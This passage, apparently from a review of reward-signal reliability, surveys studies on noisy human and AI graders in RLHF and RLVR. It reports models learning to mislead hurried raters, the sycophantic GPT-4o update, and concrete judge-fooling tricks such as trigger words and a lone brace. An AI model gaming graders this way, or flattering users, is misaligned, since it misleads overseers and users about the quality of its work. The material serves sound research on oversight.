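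The three annotators also often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from fair (above 0.2) to moderate (above 0.4). Where agreement was low, mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the cases. Most came from different thresholds for an acceptable answer (37%), different criteria (29%) and personal taste (28%). Collecting more votes doesn't settle these disagreements, because the true reward isn't defined until someone decides whose standard counts.

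Other annotator errors come from knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, according to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. The paper notes that the resulting reward models often make systematic errors, putting too much weight on length or agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness. It proposes changing the formula that converts score gaps into preference probabilities to account for how well an annotator is likely to judge each comparison. In a test with unreliable annotators, this change gave more weight to factuality, but the method depends on knowing where annotators are weak.

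Comparisons also cost a dollar or more each, so few outputs get more than a handful of raters. Suppose an answer contains an error that one qualified rater in five would notice. With three raters, the chance that at least one notices it is $1-0.8^3 \approx 49\%$, and the chance that a majority does is about 10%.

### How much extra votes help

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

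$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90$$

If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time, however many raters there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where AI judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and their most common label served as the reference. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges are worth this many independent votes:

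$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$.

A toy model shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose all raters give the same verdict on 39% of items and judge the others independently, and that each is right 80% of the time in both cases. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.39:

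| Raters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 9 | 98% | 91% | 80% |

No number of raters in the middle column would get past 92%.

Kohli's panel did worse than this model predicts. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets and a test of preferences between answers, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A developer would need reference labels to know which judge is best, so without them a panel can still protect against picking a poor one.

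Unanimous labels were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. An output that exploits a shared error can therefore pass the whole panel.

Using judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error patterns from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

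Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. By a rough estimate that treats annotators as interchangeable, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors were also correlated, though less so. Kohli's tasks all offered a few fixed answers, and the correlation may differ for long reports or code.

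### How reliability changes with the model being graded

A grader's error rate depends on the outputs it grades, so it can change when a better model produces them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

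Zhou and colleagues made the comparison on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so a different choice of problems doesn't explain the drop. The kind of mistake seems to matter more. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other surface errors that are easy to spot, while a stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

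Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions. If the weaker model is right half the time, discarding rejected solutions lowers the share of wrong ones from 50% to 25%. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, discarding them lowers the share only from 10% to about 9%. The stronger model's accepted solutions are still more often correct, but almost entirely because it made fewer errors before the judge filtered them.

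Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B are separate models, so this result is only indirect evidence about one policy during training. Gupta and Joshi treat declining reliability as a hypothesis for graders that have a reference answer, but their survey includes evidence from training with medical rubrics. As training continued under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under a strong judge.

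Answer checkers also reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to match to a reference. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of outputs on average. By the end, 47% of prompts for one model and 50% for another had produced at least one wrongly rejected answer. These last two figures are cumulative, so they would have risen even if the checker's error rate had stayed constant.

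The best-known evidence about human graders comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Each passage was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

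| Task and training reward | Human error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' true accuracy barely changed, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests. Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the increase, since the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

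Adding raters would have made some of these errors worse. If each rater independently accepts a wrong answer 65% of the time, a majority vote of five raters accepts it about 76% of the time.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the original study. They inspected its code and found that it cut the passages short before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were never given the passages. Under those conditions, a policy can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

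Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete passages and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings. Missing text alone can't explain the original result, because when they used the newer model with the incomplete passages, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return.

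The human measurements are still good evidence of what hurried raters miss when training has made text more persuasive, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect. It is also unclear how well assistance would protect the raters. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of AI assistance, including written critiques, generated test cases and debates between models, but note that researchers have rarely tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

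### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' own ratings has led to misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case is an update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

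The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account measures how much each change contributed.

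Several checks before release could have caught the problem:

- Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

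OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts and released the update. But the user trial wasn't an independent check on the new reward, because such trials use several measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' preference for flattery could therefore raise both the reward in training and the trial's results. The expert testers used a different method to judge the model, and OpenAI later concluded that they had noticed something its other measures missed.

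Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

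## When grading errors slow learning and when they redirect it

Random errors spread undeserved rewards across every kind of bad output, so no one kind gains much. Systematic errors can repeatedly reward the same kind, and a policy can learn to produce more of it. After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that this difference matters more for training than how often the grader is wrong.

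### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. Suppose a grader accepts a share $q$ of all outputs to a prompt. The rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, an accepted output gets an advantage of $(1-q)/\sigma$ and a rejected one gets $-q/\sigma$, a difference of exactly $1/\sigma$. A good output earns the higher value with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), the share of good outputs the grader accepts. A bad output earns it with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). The gap between their expected advantages is therefore

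$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that accepts bad outputs more often. Since $\sigma$ is always positive, the sign of $J$ alone decides which outputs training favours. If $b$ is the share of bad outputs and $\eta$ the learning rate, Rad and colleagues' simplest model gives

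$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

The share of bad outputs, $b$, shrinks towards zero when $J$ is positive and grows towards one when $J$ is negative. When $J$ is zero, $b$ changes only through random variation in sampling. If $b=1$, it stays there whatever the value of $J$, because the policy never produces a good output to reinforce.

The language model that checked MATH-500 answers in the previous section had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%. Its true positive rate is 83.8%, so $J = 0.838 - 0.336 \approx 0.50$. If the policy is right half the time, the judge accepts 58.7% of outputs and $\sigma$ is 0.49. Correct outputs have an expected advantage of 0.51 and incorrect ones −0.51, a gap of 1.02. A perfect grader would produce a gap of 2, so the policy learns at about half speed.

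Learning still goes in the right direction on the earlier hard prompt, where only one output in a hundred is good. Nearly everything this judge accepts is bad, but it accepts a good output 84% of the time and a bad one only 34% of the time. Training pushes many bad outputs up and similar ones down, and these pushes almost cancel. Learning slows more than before, though. In groups of eight, the gap is 0.97, compared with 2.6 for a perfect grader.

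### What happened in the coding experiments

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked each program, and the researchers replaced verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps at each setting, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

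| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was zero, and collapsed when $J$ was slightly negative. Part of the collapse may have occurred because the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit.

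Rad and colleagues also predict that as long as $J$ is positive, noise affects only the speed of learning, not the final performance. Their results don't settle this, since every noisy run ended below the clean one. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Drawing more outputs per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns, and performance remained below that of clean training. Much longer training might still close the gap, since the experiment varied the number of outputs per prompt rather than the length of training.

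The two teams disagree about which error does more damage. At $J = 0.3$, Rad and colleagues' policy learned less from a grader with only false positives, but the other team found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster on GSM8K. The formula may explain the difference, because $\sigma$ depends on how many outputs the grader accepts. At $J = 0.3$ and an accuracy of 13%, close to where the coding runs began, the advantage gap is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. At 87% accuracy, the two values swap. False positives should therefore do more damage while a policy fails most of its prompts, and false negatives should do more once it solves most of them. This would explain the different results if the small models already solved most of the GSM8K problems.

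The most important assumption here is that the error rates stay fixed, as they did by design in the coding experiments. They could change considerably as a model improves, since Zhou and colleagues' judge missed far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's. If the judge accepted 95% of correct solutions from both, $J$ would be 0.63 for the weak model and 0.12 for the strong one. The equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a value of $J$ measured before training may no longer apply halfway through.

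The derivation also treats all bad outputs to a prompt as equally likely to pass. Without that assumption, a positive $J$ guarantees very little.

### The same error rates can reward a trick

Suppose the judge with $J = 0.50$ accepts every bad output of one kind, such as answers that claim an expert has already checked them, and rejects all other bad outputs. If the accepted kind makes up 33.6% of bad outputs, the measured error rates are the same as before. With a policy that is right half the time, good outputs still have an expected advantage of 0.51. The bad outputs that the judge rejects now have an expected advantage of −1.19, and those it accepts have 0.84.

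Training then removes the ordinary bad outputs, so the trick accounts for a growing share of those that remain. The false positive rate climbs towards 100%, and $J$ falls towards $0.838 - 1 = -0.16$. Measuring $J$ only at the start would not have revealed this decline. Honest work and the hack compete in the same way in Geodesic's toy model.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong at the start of training affects how soon the damage appears. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), when that share began at one half, the grader accepted more and more outputs while the number of correct ones fell throughout the recorded run. When it began at one tenth, both numbers rose throughout, although exploits were present from the start. In a third setting, correctness began to fall only later. The paper also gives three rules for which outputs are correct, all consistent with the same training record,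 so a developer can't tell from the grader's verdicts alone which case they are in.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic grading errors on a task where the true reward is easy to compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built one flaw at a time into an otherwise perfect checker. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four outputs per problem.

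They distinguish three harmful outcomes. In a delay, the true reward lags behind clean training but reaches a similar level in the end. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls, usually to a very low level. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved in one attempt:

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
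| Starting model, before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

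Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B still performed well below the level it reached with error-free grading when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. The models coped well with systematic false negatives because they could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate began close to 100%. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to repeat certain English words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

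This escape works only if the policy can produce an answer the checker accepts. If a checker rejected all answers to a class of questions, rewording them would not help, and the policy would learn nothing from those questions.

The checker that accepted near misses caused training to plateau. By about step 50, it accepted almost every wrong answer, so most groups contained only accepted outputs and produced no update. The models kept the approximate arithmetic they had already learned.

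The two trigger words led to different results because each came with a different way of answering. When the models used "Certainly", they opened with it and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When they used "python", they wrote a short program followed by an invented result. In one example, the model reported −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The models could have added "python" to a correct solution, but training reinforced the whole pattern in which the word already appeared.

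The same outcomes appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, but they depended on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the word "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it, but accepting near misses made it collapse at most of the tolerances tested. This model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding near misses did little to encourage further improvement.

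### Conditional advantage

To predict which trigger causes which outcome, Egashira and colleagues defined a pattern's conditional advantage. They take all outputs $S_t$ that contain pattern $t$ and average the advantages $A^*$ these would have received from a perfect grader:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose half the outputs to a prompt are correct, so the standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.5. If 70% of the outputs with a particular phrase are correct, the phrase has a conditional advantage of $(0.7-0.5)/0.5 = 0.4$. If 30% are correct, the advantage is −0.4. A positive value means rewarding the phrase also tends to reward correct outputs.

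The researchers sampled 9,216 outputs from the starting model and collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 phrases, with a checker that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
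| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. The model with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. The model with "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned the arithmetic almost as well as under a perfect checker, probably because correct answers spread before the false rewards could build up. Frequency and conditional advantage explain the overall trend but don't determine the result of every run, and the trend was less consistent for single words.

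How reliably a trigger works also matters. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only 50% of the time, neither model exploited the trigger and training came close to ideal. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't end in a full collapse. Correct answers always passed, so they earned more on average than the unreliable trigger did.

A low initial error rate does little to protect training. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and restricted it to near misses on one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This checker makes strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet it led to worse outcomes, including collapse where the two-sided version had caused only a plateau. This is probably because errors on both sides push the model in opposite directions, while errors on one side push it steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

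### Which flaw does a policy exploit first?

Real judges have many flaws, and a policy may never find most of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests whether a developer can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first during training. It uses 14 tricks known to fool some AI judges, such as answering a mathematics problem with a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim that the answer is correct.

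Lyu and colleagues multiply the policy's rate of producing a trick by the judge's rate of accepting it and by the number of outputs per training step. They call the result the trick's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is 256, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that consist of the trick, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. In one run, the policy exploited a lone brace first. The starting policy gave that answer 2.46% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, so its exposure was about 4.3 rewarded outputs per step. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, on 86% of problems, but the starting policy produced it only 0.66% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.5.

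The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these tricks naturally in only 19 of 174,760 sampled outputs, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that a trick's frequency didn't depend on how readily judges accepted it.

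The 36 main runs used seven judges, three of which had no planted tricks. A run counted as exploited when wrong but accepted outputs of one kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks, which happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of its acceptance rate and its frequency. The trick with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only six of these runs. In five, the first trick to spread had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency.

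A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge graded 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers correctly (averaged over good and bad ones), yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard prompts. The model it was fine-tuned from graded 93.3% correctly, and the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

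Lyu and colleagues then ran ten further tests with predictions that they recorded before training:

- In six runs, they planted only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with either the acceptance rate or the frequency. Exposure named the first exploited trick in all six, and each took off within the predicted range of steps, though earlier than the central estimate.
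- In four runs, they blocked one trick with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it. Exposure named the winner in three of the four, and the acceptance rate alone in none. Blocking a trick that had won a main run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

Exposure predicts only which exploit takes over first. In the run where the lone brace took over first, "Thought process:" began spreading ten steps later and had replaced the brace by the end. Once an exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's own rate, so only a response that the judge accepts more often can have a positive expected advantage.

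### Why hard prompts made exploits more likely

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. The policy exploited no judge on easy prompts, which the original model had solved in five to seven of eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in prompt difficulty, and in seven of them the policy exploited the judge only on the hard prompts.

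Judges accepted the tricks about equally often on hard and easy prompts, but they accepted far fewer other outputs on hard prompts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all outputs on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. A rewarded output therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The derivation of $J$ gives a more precise condition. A trick's expected advantage is $(\text{FPR}-q)/\sigma$, so training favours it only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average output. A trick that passes 60% of the time is no better than average on an easy prompt, but on a hard prompt it is three times as likely to pass as the average output. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied a trick's frequency by its expected advantage, the resulting score separated exploited tricks from unexploited ones better than exposure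 did. Expected advantage also helps explain the failed prediction among the blocked runs. The judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time but accepted 26% of all outputs, so the trick had almost no advantage. However, the improved score would also have ranked the wrong trick first in that run.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers planted the tricks themselves. In the main runs, tricks replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a careless developer would probably include. All runs used one 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps, and the 12 exploited runs started from only three versions of it. The hard and easy prompts also came from different mixtures of sources. The tricks were crude and already known, whereas a stronger policy might find an unknown one whose exposure nobody has measured. Still, the predictions held on judges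 that the researchers had set aside for testing, and the researchers recorded those predictions in advance, which is unusual in work on reward hacking.

### Why studies disagree about imperfect graders

Some researchers conclude that an imperfect grader is good enough, while others find that grading errors do serious damage. Much of the disagreement arises because they studied different kinds of error.

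In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a policy to write short Python programs while randomly reversing test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group of outputs at once, Qwen3 8B scored within 1 percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The evaluation used only 90 problems, so larger losses are within the margin of error. Reversing a whole group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the clean one, so at 20% the policy still gets 60% of the signal.

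Errors that affect outputs separately seem to be worse than errors that affect whole groups, because they distort the comparisons within a group. The final score was 0.884 with clean training. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.883 when errors reversed whole groups and 0.863 when they reversed single outputs. $J$ is 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting.

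Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, whereas an incorrect reference answer causes the same grading error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. When every reference answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, about the same score as when it was rewarded simply for putting an answer in a box. The drop averaged 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and grew steadily as that share increased.

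On a problem with a wrong reference, the checker rejects the correct answer and accepts a specific wrong one, so $J$ is negative on that problem even if it is high across the dataset. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, which made them easy to reinforce. They probably didn't cause a total collapse because a wrong answer to one problem rarely earns a reward on another. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a response that earns a reward on one prompt loses probability on every prompt whose grader rejects it. Training therefore amplifies wrong answers that a grader accepts on many prompts and suppresses those it accepts on only a few.

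Zhu and Kang also found that earlier evidence for tolerance relied on a dataset that other researchers had treated as 100% incorrect, but at least 16% of its answers were correct, which the original checking had missed. Real human errors were also harmful. In a sample of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, 62% had errors. Across five models, training on the original sample gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on a corrected version.

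Systematic errors can also be nearly harmless if the policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the policy didn't produce more of the wrong programs over 800 steps.

The effect of grading errors can depend on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and, according to the theory, learning should only slow down.

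Some models improve even with rewards that contain no information. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping strengthens behavior the model already had. Another is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete only 3.8%. Researchers haven't settled the question, but good results from Qwen models on this benchmark are weak evidence that a grader's errors are harmless.

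With a KL penalty, grading errors that would otherwise only slow learning can permanently reduce what the policy learns. Rad and colleagues show that the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull towards the starting policy. A smaller $J$ weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to where it started, however long training lasts. This may partly explain the large losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that this work used a KL penalty, a fixed amount of training and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

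The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing completely when $J$ is negative, but the policy still ends up worse than it began.

Longer training helps a policy recover from random grading errors, as long as $J$ stays positive and no penalty holds the policy back. It doesn't always help within a realistic training budget. Xu and colleagues found that wrongful rejections by a mathematics checker slowed learning. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained model ended at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second model corrected those rejections.

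When a policy can exploit a grading error, longer training gives it more time to find the exploit. When Plesner and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score rose from 0.487 to 0.704 by step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. Each judge was used in only one run, and luck can matter a great deal. In a different experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten otherwise identical runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

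## Reward models on outputs that no one has labelled

A policy can get worse while its scores keep rising, as in Plesner and colleagues' run with a small AI judge. Researchers first measured this pattern carefully in reward models, where incomplete labelling is a major cause. A reward model's accuracy on an output depends partly on which outputs people labelled, and training moves the policy towards outputs that nobody labelled.

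### Fitting scores to comparisons

The formula $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ for the probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 comes from the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Fitting adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If the model gave probability $p$ to the choice that the rater made, the update widens the gap in that direction with a force proportional to $1-p$. A choice between two outputs with equal scores has a force of 0.5. If the chosen output was already ahead by 3 points, the force is only 0.05, and if it was behind by 3 points, the force is 0.95. When raters compare the same two outputs many times and output 1 wins a share $w$, the forces balance at

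$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Raters rarely compare the same two outputs more than a few times, though, so the model has to learn from features that many texts share. It then applies what it learned to any text. Suppose every labelled answer had between 100 and 300 words, and when one answer was 100 words longer than the other, raters preferred it 73% of the time. By this formula, a model that looked only at length would add 1 point per 100 words. It would score a 3,000-word answer 27 points above a 300-word one, a gap that implies raters would almost always prefer the longer answer, although no rater saw an answer that long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an example of this kind of error and mention that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

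The score for the 3,000-word answer is an extrapolation, but it is still a single number, and the training software treats it like any other score.

### How one lucky label can mislead a policy

A reward model can also be wrong about an output that someone has labelled. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare output 1 with output 2 a thousand times, but with output 3 only once.

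Output 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons, so the fitted gap between outputs 1 and 2 is very close to the correct value of 1. Output 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison, because raters' choices are partly random. If it wins, its observed win rate is 100%, and the gap that best fits this rate, $\ln(1/0)$, is infinite. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so longer fitting keeps raising output 3's score.

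Suppose the developer stops fitting the reward model when its scores for the three outputs are 1, 0 and 4, and the starting policy produces each output a third of the time. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the policy that maximises the penalised score gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the output's score. This policy produces output 3 about 94% of the time. The average score rises from 1.67 to 3.79, while the average true reward falls from 0.33 to 0.05.

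The 27% risk grows with the number of poorly labelled outputs. If ten bad outputs each had one comparison with output 1, the chance that at least one would beat it would be 96%. Optimization would then find that output, because it selects for the highest score and the luckiest outputs have the highest scores.

Stopping early helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that after a single update from equal scores, each output's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, that difference is about 461 for output 1, −462 for output 2 and 1 for output 3, so output 1 ranks first. The scores are still far from their correct values at that point, so Zhu and colleagues propose a method that allows longer fitting. After each pass, it replaces every label with a blend of the old label and the model's prediction. For a rarely compared pair, the label moves to 50% before the scores have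 changed much. In their tests with language models, the true reward kept growing under this method, while under ordinary fitting it declined within a few thousand steps. They add that bias in the labels may also contribute to the problem, and blending would not remove it.

### The overoptimization curves

Measuring the decline requires a true reward for every output, and human ratings would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

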